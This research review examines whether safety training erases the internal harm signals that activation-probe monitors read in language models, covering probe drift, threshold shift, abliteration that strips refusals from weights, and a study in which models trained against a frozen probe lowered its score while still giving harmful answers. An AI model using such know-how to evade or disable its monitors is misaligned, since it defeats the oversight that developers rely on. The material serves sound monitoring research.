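# Whether safety training erases the internal signals that monitors read

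## Monitors, probes and what erasing a signal would mean

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a language model while the model runs, and raises an alarm when they resemble those that harmful requests usually produce. Some monitors look for other things, such as dishonest answers. Other safety filters classify the text of the prompt or reply. An activation monitor adds very little computation because the model has already done nearly all of the work, and developers now use such monitors in commercial products. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) call them a standard tool for watching models in real time, but note that each new model needs its own monitor.

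Developers often change their models, partly for safety. Suppose a company has a monitor that flags harmful requests, with a threshold set so that 1% of harmless requests trigger it by mistake. The company decides that its model complies too often and trains it further to refuse. The new model has the same layers and vocabulary and answers most questions much as before, but the training has changed its weights and therefore the numbers that the monitor reads. The training may have erased the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests, in which case no monitor of this kind will work on the new model. The difference may instead survive in a form that the old monitor cannot read, so that the company has to collect labels and build another. Or the monitor may need only a new threshold, which takes minutes to set. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail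 Probes Under Backbone Updates*, study a deployer in nearly this position, who set the threshold once and then had the model replaced. Unless that deployer measures the false-positive rate again, they won't know that it is no longer 1%.

### Layers, activations and the linear probe

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. After any layer, the list is therefore the sum of the token's original list and everything the layers so far have added. This running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers in the residual stream at one layer, for one token. The model studied in *Language-Switching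 Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, which is typical of a mid-sized open model.

Only the last token's activation can depend on the whole prompt, because information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) reads that activation. Shire and Kim instead average over the tokens, and Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, mostly takes each coordinate's largest value across the prompt. A monitor is therefore specific to a layer and a reading rule as well as to a model.

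Most monitors are linear probes. A linear probe computes

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

where *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Researchers usually find *w* and *b* by logistic regression on labelled examples, but there is a cruder recipe that needs no fitting to speak of: average the activations of the harmful prompts, subtract the average for the benign ones, and scale the result to length one. This is the mean-difference direction.

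Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096. Harmful prompts average (4, 5) and benign prompts average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *w* = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the average benign one gives 1.4. Choosing *b* = −3.9 puts zero halfway between them, so they score +2.5 and −2.5. With the threshold at zero, a new prompt at (3, 4) scores 1.1 and sets off the alarm, while one at (2, 1) scores −1.9 and passes. Only movement along *w* changes the score. A prompt at (7, 1) is far from (3, 4) but also scores 1.1, because the step between them is at right angles to *w*.

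Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream's coordinate axes have no special standing. If one rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, the model would behave exactly as before. A probe is outside the model, so its *w* would not rotate with the rest. The probe can therefore stop working even though the model's outputs stay identical.

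### Two measures of a probe, and how they come apart

Most papers evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, so it doesn't depend on a threshold.

A deployed monitor has a strict threshold, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce ten thousand false alarms a day at a service that handles a million harmless requests daily. The second measure is therefore the detection rate at 1% false alarms, which is the share of harmful prompts the monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of benign prompts.

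Two probes can have the same AUROC but very different detection rates at 1% false alarms. For example, given 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, one probe might score every harmful prompt above 95 of the benign ones but below the other five. Its AUROC is 0.95, but its detection rate at 1% false alarms is zero, because any threshold low enough to catch a harmful prompt also flags five benign ones. Another probe might score 95 of the harmful prompts above every benign prompt and the remaining five below every benign prompt. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but it catches 95% of the harmful prompts at 1% false alarms.

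The effect is less extreme in real probes, but still large enough to matter. Across 12 small models, Llorente-Saguer compared the mean-difference direction with one tuned directly for ranking. Their average AUROCs were 0.975 and 0.982, but their detection rates at 1% false alarms were 70.6% and 79.7%. On the same test prompts, ShieldGemma, a text classifier with nine billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 and a detection rate of 30.4%. A probe's AUROC can therefore be "almost unchanged" after safety training even if its detection rate has changed substantially, especially when the AUROC is near 1. Partly for this reason, Wu and Wei plot 1 − AUROC, which makes it easier to see that a rise in AUROC from 0.97 to 0.99 removes two thirds of the ranking errors.

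### What safety training rewards

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant that declines some requests, and most of this training uses three methods.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects harmful prompts, pairs each with a written refusal, and trains the model to give every token of that refusal a higher probability. Refusals make up a small part of the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe for OLMo 3, a family of open models. Its supervised stage uses 2.1 million examples, ranging from chat to mathematics, and a safety dataset called CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of them, about half a percent.

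Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using scores based on human preferences. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote some demonstrations and then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that is higher for the kind of response people preferred. The language model then generated a response to each of a series of prompts, and the reward model scored each one. This training maximises the reward minus β times a penalty, the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from their starting values. β sets the penalty's weight.

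Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take a prompt with one preferred and one rejected response, and compute for each response how much its log-probability has risen since the start of training. Call the two rises Δ(preferred) and Δ(rejected). The loss for that pair is

−log σ(β × [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

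where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the gap between the two rises widens. In safety data the preferred response to a harmful prompt is typically a refusal, and the rejected one complies.

Every quantity in these three recipes is a probability of text or a grade for text. None includes a term for activations, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) starts from this objection to output-based training. Training still changes the activations as a by-product of adjusting the weights that produce them. The KL penalty doesn't directly protect them, because it constrains only the output probabilities. A model whose residual stream had rotated in the way Elhage and colleagues describe would incur no KL penalty.

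Refusal training arguably cannot erase the signal entirely, because a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones has to compute the difference somewhere, and that difference is what the monitor reads. This argument seems right, but it leaves open at which layer the distinction appears, along which direction, and whether a linear probe can read it. It also depends on what the training rewards. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe answers by their severity and gives credit for safe partial help, in place of a yes-or-no verdict on the request. A model trained with that reward needs some estimate of how dangerous an answer would be, which is slightly different from whether the request is harmful.

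Behaviour alone also cannot show whether safety training has erased a signal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) follows OLMo 3 through its released stages and reports the rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The rate fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose with DPO, and came partly back down with reinforcement learning, ending at 3.9% for the final instruction-following model. A probe could still work or have become useless after any of these changes.

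Some training instead removes refusals. Fine-tuning on examples of compliance does this, and Shire and Kim cite earlier work in which even harmless instruction data weakened a model's safety training. A related technique edits the weights directly. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in activation space governs whether a chat model refuses. Removing this refusal direction from the weights produces an "abliterated" model, which mostly complies. These models are useful for testing whether a model still recognizes harm after it stops refusing.

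Adversarial training has the opposite aim. The developer attacks the model during training, with hostile prompts or with disturbances injected into its activations, and rewards it for refusing anyway. When the attack disturbs the activations, the loss may still score only text, but the training now acts on the same space that the probe reads. Some related methods also include the activations in the loss itself, for example by pushing those that accompany harmful content away from where they used to be. Such methods would probably disrupt a probe built before the training more than ordinary refusal training would, and they need separate evidence.

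### Harmful requests and harmful conduct

"Harmfulness probe" can mean a probe for harmful requests or one for harmful answers. Duan's harmfulness monitor reads the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, and its labels record whether the prompt is harmful. The harmfulness probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* read the tokens of the answer, and their labels record whether the answer is harmful, so they give a signal about the model's own conduct. Dishonesty is also a matter of conduct, since a model can lie in reply to an innocent question.

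A monitor's name does not always match what it detects. Duan also has a "refusal-compliance" monitor, which is closer to a second monitor of requests than to a monitor of refusals. Its examples come from XSTest, a collection of unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them, and the labels depend on whether the prompt is safe, not on whether the model refuses. Its stability under safety training is therefore evidence about monitors of requests.

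Safety training affects the two kinds of signal differently, even when it works as intended. A request for bomb-making instructions is just as harmful after training, so a request monitor that stops flagging it has made an error. An answer monitor may stop flagging the same prompt because the model now refuses, leaving no harmful answer to detect. To test whether the answer monitor still works, researchers need harmful answers, so they usually feed the model a stored set of labelled ones. This works, though a model's internal state may differ between reading someone else's lie and telling one.

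The argument that a model needs the signal to refuse requests does not apply to the model's own conduct. A model rewarded in training for answers that look honest does not obviously need a readable internal signal of when it is lying.

### Erasure, drift, threshold shift and evasion

Two probes are enough to distinguish most of the possible outcomes. The frozen probe is trained on the earlier model and applied unchanged to the new one. The refit probe is trained from scratch on the new model's activations, using the same labelled examples.

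| Outcome | Frozen probe on the new model | Refit probe on the new model | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Ranks at or near chance | Ranks at or near chance | Refit with plenty of labels, at several layers |
| Drift | Ranks worse than before | Ranks about as well as before | Compare the two probes on the same examples |
| Threshold shift | Ranks as before, but its alarm rate has changed | Ranks as before | Count alarms on known benign prompts at the old threshold |
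| Evasion | Stops firing while the unwanted behaviour continues | Often still reads the signal | Grade the behaviour separately from the probe |

Erasure is easier to rule out than to prove. If a refit probe works, the signal is there, assuming the probe detects harm and not some quirk of wording. If it fails, it might only have had too little training data. Wu and Wei trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. On a model with half a billion parameters, the probes needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to the best error they could reach, compared with 240 on a model with 72 billion. A probe refit on a small model with only a handful of examples can therefore fail even when the signal is intact. A linear probe can also miss a signal that a more flexible classifier would find, so a claim of erasure applies only to a particular class of probes.

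In the two-number example, drift could rotate every activation by a quarter turn, moving the harmful average from (4, 5) to (−5, 4) and the benign average from (1, 1) to (−1, 1). The frozen probe then gives both averages a score of −3.7, so it no longer separates them. A refit probe finds the new direction, (−0.8, 0.6), and the averages are again five units apart. Llorente-Saguer found something like this in Gemma-3, a small Google model, where the harmfulness direction in the instruction-tuned version lies 73 degrees from that in the base version. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the base model's direction caught 17.5% of harmful prompts in the tuned model, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted to the tuned model. In three other model families, the direction turned by only 17 to 39 degrees.

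A threshold shift can occur without rotation. Adding (2, 2) to every activation in the example raises every score by 2.8, which moves the averages from +2.5 and −2.5 to 5.3 and 0.3. The ranking and AUROC stay the same, but the average benign prompt now sets off the alarm. Shire and Kim measured a real case in Mistral-7B. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions, false alarms at the frozen threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by 0.0058. They say that a monitor "fails closed" when its false alarms at least double, and "fails open" when they drop to half or less. Failing open is more worrying because the monitor has become more permissive and missing alarms draw no complaints. The usual detection rate at 1% false alarms will not show either failure if researchers pick a new threshold for the new model, as they generally do.

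Unlike the other three, evasion cannot be established from probes alone. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, researchers trained models to lower the score of a frozen harmfulness probe. The probe's loss went to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers, and a new probe fitted from scratch could still detect them. On probe scores alone, that run would look like drift. Telling evasion from drift requires knowing whether the unwanted behaviour continued. It also helps to know whether training rewarded the model for lowering the probe's score, which ordinary refusal training does not do.

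## New probes fitted to base, safety-trained and refusal-stripped models

The most direct test for erasure is to fit one probe to a base model and another to the safety-trained model built from it, then compare the two. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, using five model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers on the last token's activation at every layer. After the first few layers, the classifiers distinguished malicious questions from normal ones with over 95% accuracy, about equally well in base and chat models.

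Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn to distinguish malicious from normal questions during pretraining and that safety training connects this distinction to refusal. But the malicious questions came from published benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so the classifiers may only have learned to recognise a style of writing.

### Twelve models in four families

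Llorente-Saguer's April 2026 study controls the data more tightly. It covers three variants each of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3: the base model, the instruction-tuned model (which has had safety training along with much else) and an abliterated, or refusal-stripped, version of the instruction-tuned model. All twelve models are small, at 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters.

Each probe was fitted on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The harmful ones came from AdvBench, a list of blunt harmful instructions, and the benign ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. Another 50 of each were used to choose the layer. The test set contained none of these prompts. Its 670 harmful prompts included 300 from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two benchmarks not used in the fitting. Its 750 benign prompts included 250 from XSTest that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about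 how to kill a Python process.

Llorente-Saguer also removed the final punctuation mark from every prompt. All AdvBench prompts end with a full stop and hardly any Alpaca prompts do, so a classifier that checked only for a full stop would otherwise have had an AUROC above 0.99.

The table gives the results for the probe tuned directly for ranking. Each cell shows the AUROC, then the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

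| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 0.987 / 83.6% | 0.988 / 83.4% | 0.981 / 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5 (0.8B) | 0.987 / 84.0% | 0.979 / 79.4% | 0.974 / 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | 0.980 / 81.9% | 0.988 / 85.7% | 0.991 / 89.4% |
| Gemma-3 (1B) | 0.970 / 71.3% | 0.981 / 76.6% | 0.980 / 74.2% |

Probes fitted to the instruction-tuned models scored about as well as those fitted to the base models, so safety training had not erased the signal. AUROC rose slightly in three model families and fell by 0.008 in Qwen3.5.

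Even that fall probably comes from the choice of layer. Using the validation prompts, layer 10 was selected for the base version of Qwen3.5 and layer 22 for the instruction-tuned version. With the simpler mean-difference direction, the instruction-tuned model's AUROC was 0.964 at layer 22 but 0.987 at layer 10, which matches the base model's. A test at layer 22 alone might therefore have been reported as partial erasure.

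The detection rates are much less certain than the AUROCs. The threshold allows false positives on 1% of the 750 benign prompts, which is only seven or eight prompts, so a few unusual ones can move it a lot. The abliterated Qwen2.5 model's detection rate is 71.8%, which is 11.6 points below that of its instruction-tuned counterpart, but the 95% interval runs from 45.5% to 84.0%. The study therefore rules out a collapse of the signal in these models, but not a moderate loss at a strict threshold.

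The probes also did worse on harmful prompts from unfamiliar sources. With Alpaca as the benign set, they caught an average of 86.7% of AdvBench prompts, but only 65.0% of JailbreakBench prompts and 59.6% of HarmBench prompts. The XSTest prompts are meant to be difficult, but the probes told them from harmful prompts more easily than they did Alpaca's. With XSTest as the benign set, detection on HarmBench rose to 76.9%. One possible reason is that XSTest consists largely of questions and AdvBench of commands, so grammatical form helps to separate them. Even a random direction had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.74 when Llorente-Saguer chose the sign that worked better, so the harmful and benign prompts evidently differ in many ways.

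A probe that relied on grammar or vocabulary would still work after safety training, simply because training doesn't change the prompts. The comparison between variants is fair, since all of them received the same prompts, but it shows only that whatever these probes detect has survived.

### What the abliterated models add

A probe fitted to a chat model might detect the model's preparation to refuse instead of its recognition of harm. In a model that refuses reliably, both would occur on nearly the same prompts. Abliterated models make it possible to tell which one a probe detects, because a probe that depended on the refusal direction should fail once that direction is removed.

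Llorente-Saguer reports that the abliterated models match the instruction-tuned ones within 0.003 AUROC. This is true of the average over the four families, and of Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 individually, but AUROC drops by 0.007 for Qwen2.5 and 0.005 for Qwen3.5. These drops are still small, so on this evidence the probes do not depend on the refusal mechanism.

The argument has a gap because nobody checked how often the abliterated models refuse. Llorente-Saguer downloaded them from a community publisher and measured only their activations. Results from the base models support much the same point without relying on abliteration, since these models have had no safety training and their probes still average 0.981.

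A company that hosts modified open models could still use a probe to flag harmful requests to a model whose refusals a customer had stripped out. The probe would help less against someone who runs such a model at home, because they can leave it out.

### Two directions from the same activations

Besides taking each coordinate's largest value, as in the main results, Llorente-Saguer also tried the last token alone, at the point where the model is about to begin its answer. On the four instruction-tuned models, with prompts in chat format, these two reading rules gave harmfulness directions that were 73 degrees apart on average. Identical directions would be 0 degrees apart and unrelated ones close to 90. (The turn of 73 degrees between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3 is a separate measurement that happens to have the same size.)

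Both directions worked, with average AUROCs of 0.990 for the largest-value rule and 0.991 for the last token. Each also worked on activations produced by the other rule, with AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.940. This is possible because a direction 73 degrees from the ideal one still captures 29% of the distance between the two class averages (cos 73° = 0.29), which can be enough to separate the classes if the prompts vary little along that direction.

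The harmfulness direction a probe finds in a model depends on which tokens the probe reads and how it combines them, so a probe's failure with one choice of tokens and method would not show that the signal had gone.

The angle also makes the abliteration result less surprising. The last-token direction comes from essentially the same calculation as the refusal direction. If abliteration removes a direction close to that one, the removed direction is nearly at right angles to what the main probes read. The study doesn't include the harder test of using a last-token probe on abliterated models with prompts in chat format.

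Llorente-Saguer then tested how concentrated the signal is, by deleting the harmfulness direction from the activations and fitting a new probe to what remained. The deletion replaces each activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*

which sets every prompt's score along *w* to zero. In the earlier two-number example, *w* was (0.6, 0.8), the harmful prompts averaged (4, 5) and the benign ones averaged (1, 1). After the deletion, both averages land on the same point, (0.16, −0.12).

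Under the largest-value rule, with plain prompts, the new probes' AUROCs fell to 0.516 for Qwen2.5, 0.540 for Qwen3.5, 0.657 for Llama-3.2 and 0.680 for Gemma-3. Under the last-token rule they fell less, to between 0.719 and 0.813. (The exact figures are doubtful. For what appears to be the same last-token test on Llama-3.2, the paper gives 0.813 in one place and 0.601 in another.)

Llorente-Saguer concludes that the signal is concentrated in one direction under each rule. That seems too strong, because the test would almost always produce a large drop in probe performance towards chance, whether or not the signal was concentrated. Deleting the mean-difference direction always makes the two class averages coincide on the fitting data, even if the original difference was spread over hundreds of coordinates. Every linear probe then gives the two classes the same average score on that data,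 and can separate them only through differences in the shape of their distributions.

In a more informative variant of the test, Llorente-Saguer deleted the last-token direction from activations read by the largest-value rule, where no such guarantee applies. The refit probes' AUROCs changed by at most 0.010 with plain prompts and 0.020 with chat-formatted ones, so the largest-value probes still worked without the direction that last-token probes use. This is fairly reassuring about erasure, since training that happened to suppress one direction could leave a usable signal elsewhere in the same layer.

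### A detector built without harmful examples

A month earlier, Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, had compared base, instruction-tuned and abliterated versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 with a detector that needs no harmful examples. It starts from the last-token activations of 200 Alpaca prompts and finds the direction *c* along which they vary most. For any new prompt it computes the angle

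θ = arccos(*h*·*c* / |*h*|)

where |*h*| is the length of the activation, and flags the prompt if θ is unusually large or unusually small compared with the 200. It has to check both sides. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5, harmful prompts averaged 103 degrees and ordinary ones 67, while in Qwen2.5 the order was reversed, at 75 and 101.

The new probes separated AdvBench from Alpaca with AUROCs of 0.964, 0.950 and 0.952 in the base, instruction-tuned and abliterated versions of Qwen3.5, and 0.959, 0.942 and 0.937 in those of Qwen2.5. They separated AdvBench from XSTest with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models.

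In principle, this adds two things to the April study. The detector was fitted without harmful prompts, so it cannot have picked up the quirks of a harmful training set, and it reads the last token in abliterated models. But the perfect scores look suspicious. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* describes no step that removes final punctuation, and without that step the last token of every AdvBench prompt is a full stop. This would explain both the perfect scores and why the harmful prompts' angles varied so little, with a standard deviation of 2 or 3 degrees compared with 10 to 16 for ordinary prompts. Llorente-Saguer considers a shared sentence template the most likely cause of the low variation.

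The April study tried a similar angle-based detector after stripping the punctuation. On these two families, the detector's AUROCs were only 0.60 to 0.77, and it caught almost nothing at a 1% false-alarm rate. The April version also pooled the tokens differently and measured angles from a different reference direction, so punctuation may not explain the whole difference. Two smaller problems are that the March study chose each model's layer using the test prompts and that one of its two abliterated models was also a captioning model. The March study is weak evidence that a harm signal survives.

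### Larger models and a controlled comparison

Llorente-Saguer extended the twelve-model result to Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, using the mean-difference direction. In order of size, the AUROCs were 0.986, 0.979 and 0.992 for the base models and 0.993, 0.994 and 0.995 for the instruction-tuned ones. The extension matters because the result would be fragile if it rested on one author and models of about a billion parameters.

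An independent study, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), is mainly about how old probes perform on new models, but Tsatsos also fitted new probes to the instruction-tuned versions of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. All the prompts came from XSTest, this time including its unsafe ones, which contain the same alarming words as the safe ones. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt it was not trained on.

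| Model | Base, new probe | Instruction-tuned, new probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.948 |

These AUROCs are lower than Llorente-Saguer's but more convincing, because the task is harder to solve from vocabulary. Tsatsos's best text-only classifier reached 0.728. The probes evidently detect something beyond the wording, and it became easier to detect after instruction tuning in all four families. On prompts from OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, new probes improved in three families but fell from 0.747 to 0.735 in the Qwen2.5-Math family.

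Both studies used plain prompts for the instruction-tuned models in these comparisons, so that the base models could receive the same input. This probably understates how readable the signal is in a deployed chat model. When Llorente-Saguer put the prompts into chat format and read the last token, the average detection rate on the four small instruction-tuned models rose from 69.3% to 90.8%.

A more serious objection is that a public base model and its instruction-tuned version differ in far more than safety training. In OLMo 3's supervised stage, for example, safety examples were a tiny minority. The objection has less force because the probes didn't get worse. If they had, nobody could say which part of the training was responsible. Safety training could still have damaged the signal if some other part of the training made up for the damage. That is possible, since something in the training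 improved Tsatsos's probes, but the two effects would have to cancel by coincidence in so many families. The safety training in some of these models may also have been too light to provide a strong test, and neither author measured how often the models refuse.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples of worked reasoning, mostly mathematics and code, with no harmful content. This gives a cleaner comparison, because each model differs from its original only in the fine-tuning. On 300 harmful prompts, the share of answers that fulfilled the request rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the larger one. New probes for whether a request was harmful still stayed near 98% accuracy at both sizes.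 Because the fine-tuning made the models refuse less, the experiment doesn't test whether adding refusals erases the signal.

Averages over many kinds of harm could also hide a loss in one of them. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied moral concepts such as fairness, loyalty and authority in 14 base and instruction-tuned models. They found that the internal arrangement of these concepts emerges in pretraining and later training selectively rewires it. Later training could also selectively change how models represent particular categories of harmful request, but none of the before-and-after comparisons above gives results by category.

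Llorente-Saguer also used easy prompts, which were clean, single-turn requests in English, and says the result is most likely to fail on adversarial input. Zhou and colleagues included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and their classifiers separated these from both ordinary and openly malicious questions with high accuracy. But they ran that test only on chat models, so it cannot show whether safety training made jailbreaks easier or harder to detect.

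## Following the harm signal through a training run

Comparing a base model with its finished chat version can show that the harm signal survived, but not when it formed or which stage of training changed it. To learn that, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Most developers keep their checkpoints private, but the OLMo 3 family has a long public series of them.

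### Harm directions across OLMo 3

In a research report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through 39 checkpoints, from the random starting weights through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO to the final instruction-tuned model. At each checkpoint they computed a mean-difference direction for seven kinds of harm: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Each direction came from 1,000 prompts in BeaverTails, a dataset that sorts harmful prompts by category, and 1,000 ordinary Alpaca prompts. They read layer 15 at every checkpoint because a general-harm direction worked best there in the final model. This slightly favours the later checkpoints, since the signal may be clearer at a different layer in earlier ones.

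The directions already separated harmful from harmless prompts with AUROCs around 0.9 at the first checkpoint, before the model had learned anything. This was possible because a network with random weights still gives each word its own pattern of numbers, and the two datasets use different words. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in new vocabulary, the early AUROCs fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories but stayed close to 1 for violence and privacy.

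A more reliable test used harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, each matched with a benign copy that kept its sentence structure. On these pairs, AUROC was near chance for the untrained model and rose fairly steadily during training. A direction for true and false statements also started low and rose gradually. The harm signal therefore seems to form during pretraining, well before the model is trained to refuse. Only the matched pairs can show when it forms, because the untrained model scored high on the study's other test sets even though it could not have recognised anything.

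Maruyama and Pace then measured how far the directions turned between checkpoints. The directions fall into three groups of similar directions: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining and the base model, and everything after the base model. In all seven categories, the largest single turn comes between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, and the new direction changes little through DPO and the final model. Maruyama and Pace did not know how many training steps that gap covers, so some of the turn may reflect a lot of training between the two checkpoints.

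The harmfulness directions hardly moved between the supervised model and the final one, but the model gave more unsafe answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports that its unsafe-answer rate on AILuminate, a set of hazardous prompts, rose from 4.8% to 9.8%.

Supervised fine-tuning seems to cause drift rather than erasure. On the reworded prompts, directions recomputed after fine-tuning still had high AUROCs, and old directions often kept working too. In an earlier draft, Maruyama and Pace tested directions from one checkpoint on others. Directions from about step 80,000 of pretraining onwards still ranked prompts well in the fine-tuned models, while those from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but less well afterwards. This test used the original prompts with their telltale vocabulary, so the directions may have kept working partly because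 they were sensitive to certain words.

The turn also seems to have little to do with harm, because the average activation for harmless prompts moved at the same checkpoints as the averages for the harmful categories. Fine-tuning apparently rearranged the whole activation space, and the harmfulness direction moved with it.

The study also gives results for each kind of harm, which the before-and-after comparisons lacked. The seven directions never merged. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the general-harm direction, privacy stayed furthest away, and hate speech was in between. Most of this layout was in place by step 100,000. Supervised fine-tuning moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to general harm, and no category disappeared. This is some evidence against selective erasure, though from only one model.

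### What steering adds

A direction that separates prompts may have no effect on what the model does. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model answers. Maruyama and Pace took directions from six checkpoints and added them to the final OLMo model, then had a language model judge whether each reply was a refusal. Without steering, the final model refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions.

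Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly produced gibberish. Scaling them down kept them from overwhelming the model, but they still didn't control refusal reliably. Small doses of the directions from about step 100,000 onward changed the refusal rate predictably. Directions from the fine-tuned checkpoints were far stronger, and even small positive doses led to many more refusals.

Every direction went into the same final model, so a direction from step 10,000 might describe the early model well and still fail in the final one because the space has since rotated. The results therefore don't establish that the early model had no usable concept of harm, or that safety training sharpened that concept. The fine-tuned directions have another advantage. They come from models that refuse harmful prompts, so the difference between the two averages probably includes part of the refusal mechanism.

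Pushing towards harm could raise refusals almost to 100%, while pushing the other way reduced them only modestly. Maruyama and Pace take this as a sign that harmfulness is one of several inputs to refusal. Refusals started at 31%, so they could rise by 69 points but fall by only 31, which may explain part of the difference.

### Changing when safety data arrives

Checkpoints show when the signal changed, but not what changed it. In a controlled experiment on this question, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, 2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They kept the data sources fixed and varied when safety data was introduced.

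The safety data was made from harmful web text. A language model rewrote some of it, keeping the facts and explaining why the behaviour was dangerous, and turned the worst of it into conversations in which an assistant declines a request. In one version of the experiment, the harmful text also contained a special tag, inserted with a 5% chance at every token position. The model being trained learned to predict this tag like any other token.

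One model's training data included this material from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% and 60% of pretraining, respectively, and the fourth trained only on safe text throughout. All four then went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusal.

Sam and colleagues fitted linear probes to the final layer to tell safe web text from unsafe, using labels from GPT-4o-mini. The probes did better the earlier safety data was introduced, both before and after instruction tuning. This advantage was slight without tags and larger with them, and the model trained with tags from the start gave the highest AUROC. Probes on the first and thirteenth layers showed similar trends but separated the text less well.

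The result with tags is not very surprising. A language model computes each possible next token's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its final layer, after rescaling. A model that has learned to predict a tag for harmful text must therefore have a direction in that layer along which harmful text scores higher, and a linear probe is trained to find such a direction. The smaller effect without tags is better evidence about ordinary safety data.

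However, timing may not be the cause, because a model that starts seeing safety data earlier also sees more of it in total. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make models safer, so quantity alone can't explain their results. That is reasonable for behaviour, but separability rose steadily with an earlier start, as it would if only quantity mattered. The probes also read web pages, not requests, so they are limited evidence about a monitor that reads a user's prompt.

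Under ordinary sampling, the instruction-tuned models that best resisted harmful requests were those whose safety data was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining, not the models that were easiest to read. Introducing safety data from the beginning worked best only with SafeBeam, a decoding method that writes ten candidate continuations in parallel and repeatedly discards the half most likely to produce the harm tag next. SafeBeam in effect uses the model's own harm probe to select text, so it benefits directly from a clearer signal, while ordinary sampling does not use the probe.

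Among the base models, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. A model needs some exposure to harmful text to represent it well, and separate pretraining runs in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) support this. Models that saw more toxic text classified toxicity better and represented it more separately from other concepts. They also produced more toxic text at first, but later training could correct this more easily. Too much toxic data, however, may have made the models harder to steer. Filtering all harmful text out of pretraining might therefore weaken the signal more than refusal training does, although neither study tested a deployed monitor.

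### Refusal before safety training

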